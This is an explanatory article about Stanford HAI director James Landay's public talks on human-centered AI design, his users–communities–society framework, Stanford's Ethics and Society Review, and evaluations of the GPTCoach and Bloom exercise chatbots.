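# James Landay's public talks and interviews on designing AI for people

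## James Landay, Stanford HAI and his public record since 2019

James Landay is a professor of computer science at Stanford University and the director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), a research, teaching and policy institute that he helped found in 2019. His field is human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers and how to design computers for them. Since HAI opened, he has argued in lectures, podcasts and press interviews that good intentions are not enough to make AI good for people. He says designers must consider everyone a system affects while they are still deciding what to build, and judge the result by its effects on those people. He uses the term "human-centered AI" for AI made this way.

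Landay builds interfaces and does not invent learning algorithms. "I'm not a technical-AI expert," he told Lareina Yee, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, on its podcast episode *The case for human-centered AI*, released on 20 December 2024. He also estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the systems he had built used AI. He draws on three decades of building and testing when he discusses how people take up a new technology, but he speaks as a well-placed observer about labor markets or legislation, which reporters often ask him about.

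### From sketched interfaces to changing behavior

Landay was first interested in helping non-programmers get real power out of a computer. His father, an attorney who bought computers early, used to ask him for help, according to Stanford HAI's career profile *James Landay* (2024). He studied at the University of California, Berkeley, and then at Carnegie Mellon University, where he finished his doctorate in 1996. His dissertation was the first to demonstrate sketching in a tool for designing user interfaces, according to his Stanford HAI staff page, *James Landay*.

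The tool was SILK, short for "Sketching Interfaces Like Krazy". A designer drew a rough screen on an electronic tablet, and the sketched buttons, menus and scroll bars then worked, so the designer could try out the idea before anyone programmed it. Landay kept the drawing rough because research had found that people became less inventive when they moved from paper to a computer, and he thought a sketch kept them focused on the main idea rather than the fonts. He later made a similar program for websites, DENIM, and in 1998 co-founded NetRaker, which sold tools for testing how easily visitors could navigate a site.

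From 2003 he taught at the University of Washington, and until 2006 he also directed Intel's research lab in Seattle. His research there turned to people's everyday behavior. UbiFit, the best known of these projects, paired a pager-sized box of sensors worn on the belt with an early smartphone. Software inferred whether the wearer was walking, running or cycling, and a garden on the phone's background screen grew a flower for each bout of exercise. Another Intel project put a radio-tag reader on an older person's wrist and tags on household objects. If the wearer picked up the toothbrush and then the toothpaste, the system inferred that they were brushing their teeth. A picture frame in a relative's home showed whether the older person had eaten, moved about and taken their medicine. The system observed one person and showed the results to another, an early case of a problem central to Landay's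 later talks.

Stanford University's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026) credits Landay's SILK with foreshadowing the design programs Figma and Canva, and his UbiFit with anticipating the Fitbit and the Apple Watch. It is easy to accept that Landay's versions came first, but harder to show that the companies learned from them, and the claim comes from his employer. The Lifetime Research Award he received in 2024 from SIGCHI, the HCI branch of the Association for Computing Machinery, is better evidence of his standing because it reflects the judgment of his own field.

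### His posts at HAI

Landay joined Stanford in 2014. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher, proposed the institute in 2016 to John Etchemendy, a philosopher who was then the university's provost. Li and Etchemendy recall in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019) that Li brought in Landay and Chris Manning, who works on machine learning and linguistics, to develop the idea. HAI formally opened on 18 March 2019, and Stanford now counts all four as founders. Landay insisted on "human-centered" in the name. He took the word from his own discipline, often called human-centered computing, and soon noticed that colleagues elsewhere in the university meant quite different things by it.

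Landay first served as vice director of HAI. He has that title in the April 2023 biography in UCL ELLIS's *'AI For Good' Isn't Good Enough* (2023), and HAI still used it on 30 January 2024. Two weeks later, the title slide of Landay's *"AI for Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2024) listed him as "Co-Director". He seems to have been acting co-director before he was fully appointed, since Stanford HAI's undated *Leadership* page lists him as acting co-director with Li on leave, and HAI was calling him "newly appointed" as late as August 2024. Stanford University's *Human-Centered AI* (2026), the notice for a webinar on 28 January 2026, still lists him as co-director.

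In May 2026 Stanford merged HAI with its Data Science initiative, kept the HAI name and made Landay director of the combined institute. Exactly when he first became director is unclear. Stanford University's *Why Stanford is restructuring for AI's next era* (2026) calls him the "newly appointed director" of the new institute, but the merger announcement describes him as "continuing" as director, and HAI's list of his press appearances already gives him the title in an entry for 2 April.

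### The starting point: the 2019 podcast

Four months after HAI opened, Landay explained his method at length on "The Future of Everything", a Stanford radio show and podcast. Its host, the bioengineer Russ Altman, had also helped to plan HAI. The transcript, in Stanford Engineering's *James Landay*, is the best record of Landay's starting position.

He began with user-centered design, which means basing a system's design on the needs and abilities of its users and testing it with them repeatedly. He told Altman that engineers tend to make a new hammer and go looking for nails. He wanted them to observe and interview a group of people first, find out what was going wrong for them, and only then ask which technology might help. His example was a program that detects skin cancer better than a doctor. Before building on it, he would want to know whether doctors were making mistakes, taking too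 long, or finding the work hard, or whether patients needed a check they could do at home. Each answer leads to a different product. For example, a clinic whose doctors are accurate but overbooked would gain little from a more accurate detector but might gain a lot from one that sorts the urgent cases from the rest.

Landay qualified the method. It would be "probably a little dishonest", he said, to claim that starting from users alone always works best. University researchers often have a technology already and look for a use for it, so the work runs in both directions. His own education project, the Smart Primer, began with a novel and a device, and users became involved when it was tested. The Smart Primer is a storybook on a tablet in which children do learning activities as the plot unfolds. The idea came from Neal Stephenson's 1995 novel *The Diamond Age*, where a girl learns to read,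 and later to fight, from a book of this kind. Landay read the novel as a graduate student and thought the device impossible. When the iPad came out in 2010, he recognized it as the hardware such a book would need. He and his students later wrote stories, including one in which the reader becomes an apprentice to Archimedes and measures volumes with real water, and revised them after watching children use them. The stories worked "well for some and not others".

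He also cautioned that finding out what people need is "more of an art" than a science, and told students that talking to five or ten people does not produce a scientific result. Such interviews can inspire a design, but showing that the design works takes a different kind of study.

Landay cited exercise trackers, which can count steps perfectly and still do their owners no lasting good. By the figures he quoted, a third of Fitbit owners quit within three months and half within six, mostly because the novelty had worn off and the device had become a reminder of failure. UbiFit's garden had a related weakness, because it emptied every Sunday and the user had to start again. Its successor, WhoIsZuki, replaced the garden with a story about a hero and a villain, told in thirteen illustrated chapters, which advanced as the user exercised. A Stanford scholar of narrative helped write it. Asked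 about results, Landay said his group was still trying to show that such displays change behavior over the longer term.

The conversation barely covers the community around the user. Landay treated "human-centered" and "user-centered" design as the same thing. He mentioned other people only in passing, as when he described a project on buildings that sense stress and adjust the light or sound, and said that workers must not feel their boss was tracking them.

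### From users to society, and from interfaces to generative AI

By January 2023 the two names no longer meant the same thing. The abstract of Landay's lecture for Vienna's technical university, *AI For Good Isn't Good Enough* (TU Wien, 2023), makes designing for users only the first of three requirements, and the other two concern communities and society as a whole. The technology he discussed also changed. *HAI Weekly Seminar with James Landay* (Stanford HAI, 2021) was about interfaces, and whether they amplify what people do or hide the work in a black box. His slides from February 2024 include ChatGPT, the image generator Midjourney and the programming assistant Copilot.

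Those three products are generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, sound, video or code. ChatGPT is built on a large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces and interprets language. An LLM assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that could come next, and the program around it usually picks among the likely ones with some randomness, so the same question can bring different answers. A chatbot's designer therefore knows only what it tends to do, while the designer of an ordinary web form knows what each button will do. Landay said in the McKinsey interview that this unpredictability makes such systems harder to design and their failures harder to guard against.

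Developers usually measure that tendency with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks for scoring and comparing models. Landay objects that a high score is weak evidence that a system benefits its users, which follows quite directly from the abandoned Fitbits.

Generative AI also improved the prospects of his own projects. A storybook that adapts its plot and pictures to an individual child was not feasible in 2019. By August 2024 he thought it was becoming possible, though he still expected the Smart Primer to take another five to ten years.

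### Talks and interviews, 2019 to 2026

Much of Landay's public record consists of one lecture. After Vienna, he gave it at University College London and then at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML (Landay, 2023, *"AI For Good" Isn't Good Enough*). Stanford HAI's *"AI For Good" Isn't Good Enough* (2024) announced it for an evening at Stanford with BayCHI, the San Francisco Bay Area's HCI society. The abstract in UCSD Design Lab's *AI and the New Information Age* (2024) is almost word for word the one from Vienna. MBZUAI's *Reimagining AI design for a more human-centered future* (2025) reported that he made the argument in Abu Dhabi, and he promised in a post on the social network Bluesky to bring it to the TNW technology conference in Amsterdam (Landay, 2025). A version for Stanford undergraduates (Landay, 2025, *"AI for Good" Isn't Good Enough*) introduces foundation models,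 the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, near the start. Eight appearances in under three years show persistence, but repeating the argument doesn't add support for it.

Landay's conversations cover a wider range of topics. He sat on a dozen panels at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, and Stanford HAI's *Davos 2024* (2024) collects his impressions. An undated article by the German broadcaster DW quotes him on the data behind language models. In Munich, he appeared on stage with Ina Fried, a technology reporter at Axios (DLD, 2025). Back in Davos, he told the consulting firm BCG (2026) that HAI's research helps companies use AI responsibly and that the companies' difficulties keep the research tied to real problems. This applies his 2019 rule about users to companies.

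| Date | Venue | Format | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 July 2019 | "The Future of Everything" | Podcast | Understanding people's problem before building |
| 7 April 2021 | HAI, "Smart Interfaces for Human-Centered AI" | Seminar | Interfaces that augment people |
| 24 January 2023 | TU Wien, online | Lecture | "AI for Good" lecture: users, communities, society |
| 21 April 2023 | University College London | Seminar | Same lecture |
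| 2023 | ICML | Workshop talk | Same lecture |
| January 2024 | Davos | Panels | Company adoption, present risks |
| 13 February 2024 | BayCHI, at Stanford | Lecture | Same lecture, with generative AI |
| 10 April 2024 | UC San Diego | Talk | Same lecture |
| 30 July 2024 | *San Francisco Examiner* | Press | California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 |
| 20 December 2024 | McKinsey, "At the Edge" | Podcast | Design process, mixed teams, education |
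| 2025 | DLD, Munich | Stage interview | Human-centered AI |
| Reported 19 May 2025 | MBZUAI, Abu Dhabi | Talk | Same lecture |
| 20 June 2025 | TNW, Amsterdam | Conference talk | Same argument |
| 14 July 2025 | *San Francisco Examiner* | Press | AI and jobs |
| 23 October 2025 | *Fast Company* | Press | AI browsers and product design |
| 19 November 2025 | Stanford course CS147 | Class | Same lecture, with foundation models |
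| 30 December 2025 | CNN Business | Press | AI in 2025 and the year ahead |
| January 2026 | Davos, with BCG | Video interview | HAI's work with companies |
| 23 January 2026 | *Forbes* | Press | What "AI for good" means |
| 28 January 2026 | Stanford, online | Webinar | Designing systems people trust |
| 2 April 2026 | *New York Times* | Press | Chatbots for medical advice |
| May 2026 | Stanford University | Published Q&A | The merger and its purpose |
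| 30 May 2026 | *San Francisco Examiner* | Press | Technology and productivity growth |
| 16 September 2026 | *San Francisco Examiner* | Press | "AI doomerism" and policy |

The press entries come from the list on Landay's Stanford HAI staff page, which gives a headline and a one-sentence summary for each article. Most of the summaries give his topic but not his opinion. For instance, the summary that he "addresses" chatbots as a source of medical advice doesn't show whether he is for or against them. In the two that do include his opinion, he told *Fast Company* that AI labs need to invest more in product design, and in *Forbes* he urged designers to think about the wider communities that AI systems affect.

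## Designing AI for users, communities and society

Landay's remark in *Forbes* about wider communities summarizes a lecture he has been giving since 2023, "'AI for Good' Isn't Good Enough". "AI for good" is a common label for projects that apply AI to causes like health or education. Landay argues that choosing such a cause does little to determine whether the finished system will help anyone. He doesn't object to the causes themselves, and he chose health, education and the environment for his own research.

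He sees such projects going wrong in two ways. Sometimes the AI doesn't work. His example at HAI's fall conference in November 2022, as The Stanford Daily reported, was the rush in 2020 to build models that would diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients were in danger. A team led by the epidemiologist Laure Wynants at Maastricht University assessed 232 of them and found none fit for clinical use and only two worth developing further. In other cases the experts solve the wrong problem. Landay quotes Curt Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, who thinks it is a mistake to ask whether AI will replace radiologists, and expects radiologists who use AI to replace those who don't. Anyone who agrees with Langlotz will build a tool that fits into a radiologist's working day rather than a substitute for the radiologist.

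The COVID models are good evidence that skilled people with good intentions can produce nothing usable. They are weaker evidence for Landay's remedy, because nobody built a second set of models with doctors and patients on the team for comparison. Some of the failures may also have come from faults in the data that a careful statistician could have caught without consulting patients. Landay promises only a "better chance" of a positive impact in his slides.

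In the lecture, whether a project is human-centered depends on whom the designers study when they look for problems, develop solutions and evaluate the result. Stanford HAI's 2024 profile of Landay gives two examples that don't qualify. In the first, an AI researcher chooses health as a topic without considering how the work will affect doctors, patients and society. In the second, a sociologist studies an algorithm's effect on workers only after it is in use. Many people would call the sociologist's work human-centered, but Landay's definition is stricter than the everyday one because it requires the study to come early enough to change the design.

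### Three levels in one building

Landay's most developed example is a building that senses stress, like those he mentioned on the 2019 podcast. Its large wall displays, lighting and sound can all change. He works on it with Sarah Billington, a Stanford professor of civil and environmental engineering.

The user level is the user-centered design Landay described in 2019. Designers apply it before and while a system is built, for the people who will operate or occupy it. For the building, the research began with an experiment that Douglas and colleagues published in 2022 and that Landay describes in his slides. They placed 412 people in settings that differed in three ways: natural or artificial materials, natural or artificial light, and pictures that did or did not show a diverse range of people. Natural materials and windows lowered the stress people reported. Skin sensors, which detect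 the slight sweating that comes with stress, also showed a smaller reaction to a stressful event among people surrounded by natural materials.

The next step is to track such effects in real buildings by combining data from the building, personal devices and questionnaires to estimate things such as people's stress, creativity and physical activity. Occupants have good reason to worry about this tracking, so the team makes every study opt-in, works on data security and consults those involved about privacy. Landay tells his audience that all of this is "only user-centered", though many projects would consider the ethics done at that point. This approach can produce a room that occupants like, on terms they accept, and still fail to consider the other people the sensors detect.

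At the community level, designers involve people the system affects even if they never operate it. Landay wants this to happen early, through participatory design, in which those people take part in design decisions. For the building, he lists delivery workers, visitors and the food vendors outside. He also lists people with invisible disabilities, or with marginalized identities they don't wish to disclose. A stress sensor could expose what they would rather keep private. Many of them presumably work in the building, so the user and community levels overlap. One person can enjoy the better lighting as a user while belonging to a group that the system puts at risk.

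His slides include one participatory method in some detail, a workshop that Haghighi, Jörke and colleagues published in 2023. It has three rounds:

1. Participants anticipate what a technology might lead to, and turn the results into a deck of cards.
2. They practice "implication design", which means building a product's ethical implications into its form. One model for this is Eyecam, a webcam in the shape of a human eye that blinks and looks around. Another is Alias, a device that sits on a smart speaker and blocks its microphone until the owner wants to use it.
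3. They use the cards to play a role-playing game.

Three groups of older adults took part in design work of this kind. In the scenario Landay showed students in 2025, a doctor programs a talking device to ask an older person about their health, report back, make recommendations and keep them company. One participant wanted the doctor, a nurse, the building's security staff, family and friends each to see different things. Another asked for a blue button to calm a person who is panicking, a red one to stop everything and a yellow one to resume. These are usable requirements, whereas an engineer working alone might well have provided a single privacy setting.

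A third idea shows a weakness of participation, which brings in only the interests of the people the designers choose to include. A participant proposed a doorway sensor that would detect how much money a caregiver carried in and out, and stop anyone who left with more. The fear of theft is reasonable, but the device would search a low-paid worker at every visit. Landay describes the groups only as older adults. Had the team asked home health aides, it would probably have heard a different proposal.

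At the society level, designers forecast what will happen if the system becomes common, and they try to reduce any harm throughout the project. They consult subject experts more than members of the public. For the building, Landay raises the issue of privilege and asks who gets to be inside "these fancy buildings" at all, but he doesn't offer a way to answer the question. If wood and daylight do reduce stress, and mainly well-paid people work among them, a successful product could widen a gap in health. Designers who considered only users and communities would miss this problem, because the people left out are not users and never come near the building.

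### Cars, robots and browsers

He applied the same scheme to self-driving cars at the fall conference on 15 November 2022. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022), published eight days later, gives the fullest account. The driver's needs and abilities should determine what appears on the console. The car has to work with cyclists and pedestrians from the start. Transportation experts should then help forecast the effect on a whole region. Landay cited a Texas study that predicted worse congestion, because people who no longer have to drive will move farther from work and commute in. He asked whether the money should go to public transportation instead, and he ended the car example with the same question in his slides from 2023, 2024 and 2025.

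The question is a good one, but it is put to the wrong people. A car company can redesign a console and program its software to give cyclists more room, but it doesn't run the buses and has no reason to cancel its product in favor of them. Voters and transportation authorities could act on the forecast, but they are not on the design team.

The conference's slogan was "AI in the loop, humans in charge". Engineers call a system "human in the loop" when it runs mostly by itself and occasionally consults a person. HAI reversed the phrase to mean that a person does the work and makes the decisions, with AI as a tool. Most of the reasoning in Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022) comes from Russ Altman, Landay's co-host, who wanted human control to be the default and autonomous systems to be rare. Altman had wondered whether a set of clear principles would be enough, and Landay asked whether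 human-centered AI needs "an entire new design process".

Landay's slides list "augment, not replace" as a separate principle from the three levels of users, communities and society, and the two can conflict. The levels determine whom to consult, and those people may want more automation than the principle allows. A blind person, for example, might find a self-driving car far more useful than one that assists its driver. Landay has not said which should take priority when the community wants replacement.

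In Stanford HAI's annual report for 2025, Landay says that robots, unlike purely digital AI, interact with people physically, so designers can't ignore safety, ethics or the user's experience. He wants robots designed to enhance human potential, fit people's values and spread their benefits through society, but he doesn't say how to achieve this. Stanford HAI also reports that he called for more investment in product design in a *Fast Company* article on AI browsers, which use software agents to carry out tasks on the web for the user. His point concerns users, but an agent that books and buys things also affects the businesses and people it deals with.

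Fei-Fei Li, who led HAI with Landay, uses a similar scheme. O'Reilly's account of a podcast with her describes three concentric rings: the individual, the community and society. She uses them to sort concerns about AI, placing dignity, agency and privacy with the individual; creative work and fair rewards for creators with the community; and jobs and governance with society. Landay uses nearly the same rings to decide whom designers should consult and when. His version is easier to check, because one can ask a company whether it spoke to any cyclists, for example.

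### Why he wants the ethicist there on the first day

Landay said in his talk at MBZUAI that computer scientists and engineers have no training in thinking about communities or society. He therefore wants designers, social scientists, humanists and experts in the field where the AI will be used, such as doctors or lawyers, to work on the project as full partners from the beginning. The abstract of his lecture also lists community members as part of the team.

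His second reason is about power inside companies. Firms usually have a safety or "responsible AI" group that checks a product before release, when there is a lot of pressure to ship. Landay told McKinsey that these groups "don't quite have the social capital to stop it". People who have worked on the product all along would find problems sooner and have more standing to insist on a change. His example was computer vision software that could not recognize Black women. He said the fault was not very hard to fix, but the companies discovered it only after release, when critics shamed them in public.

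The example supports early testing more clearly than it supports mixed teams. Engineers can compare error rates for different groups of faces without a sociologist, if someone thinks to ask for the comparison. Landay expects a mixed team to be more likely to ask, which seems right. His argument about standing is weaker. An ethicist on the product team has her colleagues' trust, but she also shares their deadline and often their boss, and Landay gave McKinsey no example of such a person delaying a release.

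Mixed teams also have drawbacks. Landay has a project with an English professor and a medical researcher, and found that they meant different things by "pilot study". He thinks such confusion sometimes leads to new ideas. HAI deliberately funds mixed teams. Landay said the only criterion for its internal research grants is whether a project brings together people from different schools or departments.

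### What changed in the slides

Between January 2023 and November 2025, Landay updated the technology in the lecture but kept the method the same. In the 2023 version he illustrated AI's spread with scientific discovery, language processing and fashion, and joked that social robots had not arrived "yet". By February 2024 he had added generative AI and the workshops with older adults. The 2025 version, for Stanford students, adds AI agents, which he calls the "next evolution", and puts "Human + Agent Collaboration" under Langlotz's remark about radiologists. It also adds video-game addiction and damage to reputations to the harms, which already included the manipulation of social networks and biased criminal sentencing. A new passage near the end is about the shortage of workers to care for older people, and sensing technology that might help people stay at home while improving their aides'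 skills.

He also cut a slide, used in 2023 and 2024, that set earlier work beside the three levels, including Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression*, Sasha Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice*, Friedman and Hendry's *Value Sensitive Design* and guidelines for human-AI interaction by Amershi and colleagues. Much of the scheme joins existing lines of work, and without that slide students could think it more original than it is. He also dropped a closing quotation from the historian Ibram X. Kendi, who had told design students that what was missing was "an analysis of power". Power is now the topic Landay covers least in the lecture, though he may simply have needed the time for newer material.

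Landay defines human-centered AI the same way in all three versions, and he uses the same two products, the car and the building, to illustrate the user, community and society levels. The 2025 lecture opens with foundation models but never applies the method to one. The closest example to that is the talking device for older adults.

### Whose community, and whose decision?

That gap matters because designing at the community level requires identifying the community. For a car or a building, designers can start with the people nearby. People use a general-purpose language model to write job applications, look up symptoms, produce propaganda and do homework, and those affected by these uses have almost nothing in common. At MBZUAI, Landay advised starting with the community just beyond the direct users. He told McKinsey that designers should ask in advance what harm a system might do if it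 became very successful. Neither suggestion is specific enough for a chatbot developer to work out whom to invite into the design process.

In Landay's defense, his method could apply to products built on a model, because the community they affect can be identified. A hospital that buys a chatbot for its patients can find the nurses, relatives and interpreters it will affect. But Landay told McKinsey that companies building on someone else's model gain only a little more control by adding their own data, because they know nothing about the data the model was trained on. Since the hospital can't change the underlying model and its developer can't identify the community, the method would work only if the hospital's findings reached the developer and influenced its decisions. Landay has not described how that would happen.

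Michael Bernstein, a Stanford computer scientist, presented a partial technical answer at the 2022 conference, a "jury learning" system for moderating online content. Developers still choose whose views the software should follow, but the system lets them make that choice explicit.

If the right people do take part, they may change the product, or they may only make it look as if someone had agreed to it. Landay speaks of bringing them into "the conversation" and says that some may turn out to be users whom the designers had overlooked, but he doesn't give them a vote or a veto. Under the method, a manufacturer that drops the red stop button doesn't have to explain why to the person who asked for one.

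Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University described a stronger arrangement at the same conference, in which her group studies automation in hotels and casinos with the union Unite Here. After one casino replaced its bartenders with machines, the cocktail servers complained that the drinks were poor, the machine was slow, they had to send in smaller orders to avoid contamination, and their tips had fallen. A workshop could have predicted much of this, but a union can also bargain over it, which is harder for an employer to ignore than a workshop exercise.

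Landay has addressed more directly whether firms have a reason to pay for any of this. He told McKinsey that fixing a problem early in the design costs much less than fixing it after release, and that the risk of lawsuits and bad publicity should make companies careful. When someone has bad intentions or makes a major mistake, he wants law and policy to ensure that the harm "carries a cost". These incentives apply to the faulty vision software, which embarrassed the companies that sold it, but not to the congested roads, where the product works, the buyers are happy, nobody has made a mistake, and the harm falls on people who never bought a car. Landay's society level is meant to catch this kind of harm, which firms have the least reason to look for.

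He presents the method as unfinished. In November 2022 he said the field was in "the early days" of finding the right design processes, and in May 2025 he repeated this almost word for word. In his interview with BCG, he listed a new design process for companies among the questions he was working on.

### A test at Stanford: the Ethics and Society Review

The closest thing to a trial of society-level design took place at HAI. In *ESR*, Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe the first year of Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, a panel that examines how proposed AI research might affect society. American universities already have review boards for research on people, but under federal rules those boards are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. A project on an algorithm can therefore go ahead without ethical review.

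Researchers must complete the new review before the funder releases their grant money, although the funder keeps the final decision. Applicants add a short statement to their proposals that explains the main risks to society and to groups within it, the principles they will follow to reduce those risks, and how the research design applies those principles. The funder first judges the proposals on merit. A panel of faculty from fields including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy then reads the ones the funder wants to support, and can raise new risks, suggest collaborators and ask for changes. In one of the paper's examples, a team building AI to keep students enrolled might realize that the system could learn to focus on the students who are easiest to keep. The team could respond by recruiting a specialist in inclusive education and testing whether the system works equally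 well for different groups.

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It went back to the researchers at least once on all the large grants and 29 percent of the small ones. Its most common concerns were harm to minority groups, the absence of affected people from the research plan, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data. Designing at Landay's community level is supposed to catch the first two, and the panel's experts found them by reading proposals.

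Afterward, 58 percent of the researchers surveyed said that the review had influenced their project's design, and all of them were willing to go through it again. Stanford University's page on the review gives the margins of error as 37 to 77 percent for the first figure and 87 to 100 percent for the second. Ranges that wide are consistent with a survey of about 26 people, 15 of whom said the review had influenced their design. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Bernstein says he had expected complaints about red tape and that the lack of them surprised him.

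So researchers will put up with a compulsory early review, and a fair number say it changes their plans. The study doesn't show whether the changes were large or whether they benefited anyone outside Stanford. It had no comparison group, and it relied on what researchers said about a process that controlled their funding, though the team brought in outsiders to conduct the interviews. The panel, which consisted of professors, could tell researchers to consult the people their project would affect, but those people had no seat on the panel. Bernstein and colleagues themselves warn that compliance procedures inside organizations can turn into "window dressing".

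The review was still a requirement for HAI's research grants in November 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024). Its organizers also recommended the lessons to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American academic research. Though the review has continued, Stanford's page on it still relies on the first-year survey for evidence.

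Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could copy the arrangement by requiring an ethics review before its teams get something they want, such as permission to hire. That would give the ethicists the leverage that Landay says they lack. But the company's leaders would have to impose the review on their own teams and accept delays when the panel sent a project back.

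## Evaluating AI beyond accuracy, and the case for open university research

An ethics panel can only predict how a system will affect people, so someone has to check the actual effects later. Landay thinks AI developers mostly measure model performance instead. They publish accuracy, the share of test questions a model answers correctly, and benchmark scores that rank models against each other. Neither shows whether a nurse or a student does better with the system than without it.

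Landay seldom discusses evaluation in detail in interviews. He told McKinsey that human-centered AI includes how people evaluate systems, and he advised companies to test "very thoroughly", but he didn't mention benchmarks. The full argument is in two publications he wrote with Stanford colleagues in 2026. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao et al., 2026) surveys the research on language models and the people they affect. *Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Zhao, Ziems et al., 2026), which HAI released on 1 July, condenses that survey into a report for company executives. Both have doctoral students as lead authors, so the details may be more theirs than his. The idea was familiar at HAI before then. According to Stanford HAI, Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research said at the 2022 conference that developers ask what models can do when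 they should ask what people can do with them.

### What a score leaves out

Zhao and colleagues compare most benchmarks to school exams. A model works alone on multiple-choice questions or programming tasks and gets a single score. Real users ask a vague question, misread the answer, ask again and then decide whether to act on it. Ziems and colleagues cite a comparison of 20 benchmarks for audio models, in which no single benchmark correlated strongly with how well the models did in live interaction. This is direct evidence that benchmarks can be a poor guide to how well a model works with real users, though only for audio models.

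Scores can also be too high. Developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, which often includes published test questions, so a good score may partly reflect memorization. Other measures penalize good answers. BLEU, an automatic measure long used for machine translation, counts the words and phrases that a translation shares with a reference version, so it gives a lower score to a correct translation that uses different words.

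After the Davos meeting in January 2024, Landay pointed out that accuracy also leaves out what users can do about a system's mistakes. He told Stanford HAI that few AI tools or companies accept feedback and act on it, and that if he can't correct a mistake or get a response from the company, he may not trust them in the future. Suppose two programs that take notes for doctors each get one drug name in a hundred wrong. One saves the doctor's correction, and the other repeats the error at the next visit. They score the same on a fixed test, but the doctor will soon stop relying on the second. Landay was describing his own reaction and cited no study, but the idea would be easy enough to test by recording whether users notice an error, whether they can correct it and whether it comes back.

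### What to measure, and for how long

Ziems and colleagues would keep using benchmarks to judge a model's output, but add measures of how people experience the system, such as whether they find it helpful and whether it works equally well for different groups. To measure effects on society, they favor randomized trials and long studies. In one trial they describe, some tutors had an AI assistant that suggested feedback and others did not, so that researchers could compare how their students performed. The students, who never used the AI themselves, are an example of what Landay means by the community around the user.

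Zhao and colleagues want companies to measure productivity, decision-making, skills and well-being in real work, and to watch for harms that build up slowly, such as repeated flattery from a chatbot, loss of professional skills, or emotional dependence. Testing single answers would miss these harms because each answer can look harmless.

Landay's lecture covers user tests and forecasts. Zhao and colleagues add evidence before release, monitoring afterward, and a decision about when to retire a product that no longer helps. It is less clear how long a study should last. People tend to overrate a tool while it is new, yet Ziems and colleagues give one week as their example of a long-term evaluation. In a one-week study, most of the Fitbit owners Landay describes as having stopped using the device would have counted as satisfied users.

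### Testing an AI exercise coach

Landay's own group tried this kind of evaluation on a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. *GPTCoach* (Jörke, Vainio and colleagues, 2024) began with interviews of 12 health professionals and 10 people who might want coaching. The professionals said they avoid giving unsolicited advice, and one described sitting in "the passenger seat" while the client drives. Chatbots usually do the opposite, because developers train them to answer questions and solve problems.

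The researchers therefore built GPTCoach around motivational interviewing, a counseling method in which the counselor draws out the client's own reasons to change. They added a series of steps around OpenAI's GPT-4 rather than retraining it. Before each reply, the system checks which topic of the coaching session the conversation has reached, picks one of 11 counseling strategies, and checks whether the reply should include data from the client's phone or watch.

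Sixteen people aged 21 to 71 then used GPTCoach for one session of about an hour, with three months of their own activity data loaded. They thought aloud as they typed, and afterward answered questions and filled in a survey. The researchers also hired six trained coders, who classified the chatbot's behavior in each transcript using a scheme for assessing human counselors.

Participants rated GPTCoach 4.8 out of 5 both for making them feel supported and for how comfortable they felt sharing concerns, and 3.7 for offering new insights. The coders classed 93 percent of its behaviors as consistent with motivational interviewing or neutral. About 62 percent actively followed the method, while almost a third consisted of giving information, which counts as neutral. One experienced coder rated GPTCoach as comparable to counselors in training. Its replies were also too long, at two to three times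 the length of the client's.

To find out what the added steps contributed, the researchers simulated 160 conversations about obstacles to exercise and had both GPTCoach and plain GPT-4 reply. A coder who didn't know which system wrote each reply classified them all.

| Measure | GPTCoach | Plain GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviors consistent with the method | 54.2% | 43.9% |
| Behaviors contrary to the method | 3.5% | 17.1% |
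| Replies that persuade or advise without permission | 8.1% | 43.1% |
| Replies that ask a question | 98.1% | 20.0% |

The sessions also gave some support to Landay's remark about trust. They showed how GPTCoach's behavior affected participants' trust, which a test of its medical knowledge would not have shown. GPTCoach tended to treat activity data as fact, and when the data were wrong, the conversation could go off course and the participant could lose trust. One participant with back pain distrusted GPTCoach at first, because such systems usually ignore such pain, but trusted it more once it took the pain into account.

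The study couldn't show whether GPTCoach gets anyone to exercise, since each person used it once, with a researcher supervising. No one tried a different coach for comparison, so some of the high ratings may reflect novelty or politeness. All 16 participants lived in the United States, owned iPhones and had some education beyond high school, and 15 already wanted to be more active.

The group's next study measured exercise. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2025) put the coach into a phone app as a bee named Beebo and ran a four-week trial with 54 people. They randomly gave about half of them a version without the language model. It still had goals, weekly plans, reminders and a garden that grew with the user's activity, much like UbiFit's. Jörke told Stanford University (2026) that this version was as good as most health apps.

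People with Beebo spent more than five times as long in the app as people without it. They reported enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. But they showed no clear advantage in physical activity. Both groups became more active, and the number of participants who reached the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled.

The researchers hadn't designed the trial to establish a difference in activity, and they argue that a better attitude may help people keep exercising in the longer term. Four weeks is too short to tell. Even so, the result supports Landay's case for measuring real effects, though it somewhat weakens the case for his own project. User ratings and time in the app alone would have suggested that the coach worked far better than an ordinary one. Ziems and colleagues call the changes in participants' beliefs the "most consequential outcomes" of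 the two studies, which is a generous assessment because the system was meant to get people to move more.

### Slow studies and fast models

Studies like these take time that a model developer may not have. A benchmark is quick and cheap, uses the same questions for every model, and can be repeated by anyone. The GPTCoach study, by contrast, required 22 interviews, 16 supervised sessions and six paid coders, and OpenAI had released newer models by the time the group presented it at CHI, the main HCI conference, in April 2025. Results can also become misleading as tools change. Ziems and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Becker and colleagues in which AI tools made software developers slower. The finding was surprising and useful at the time, but coding tools have improved so much that it is poor evidence about current ones.

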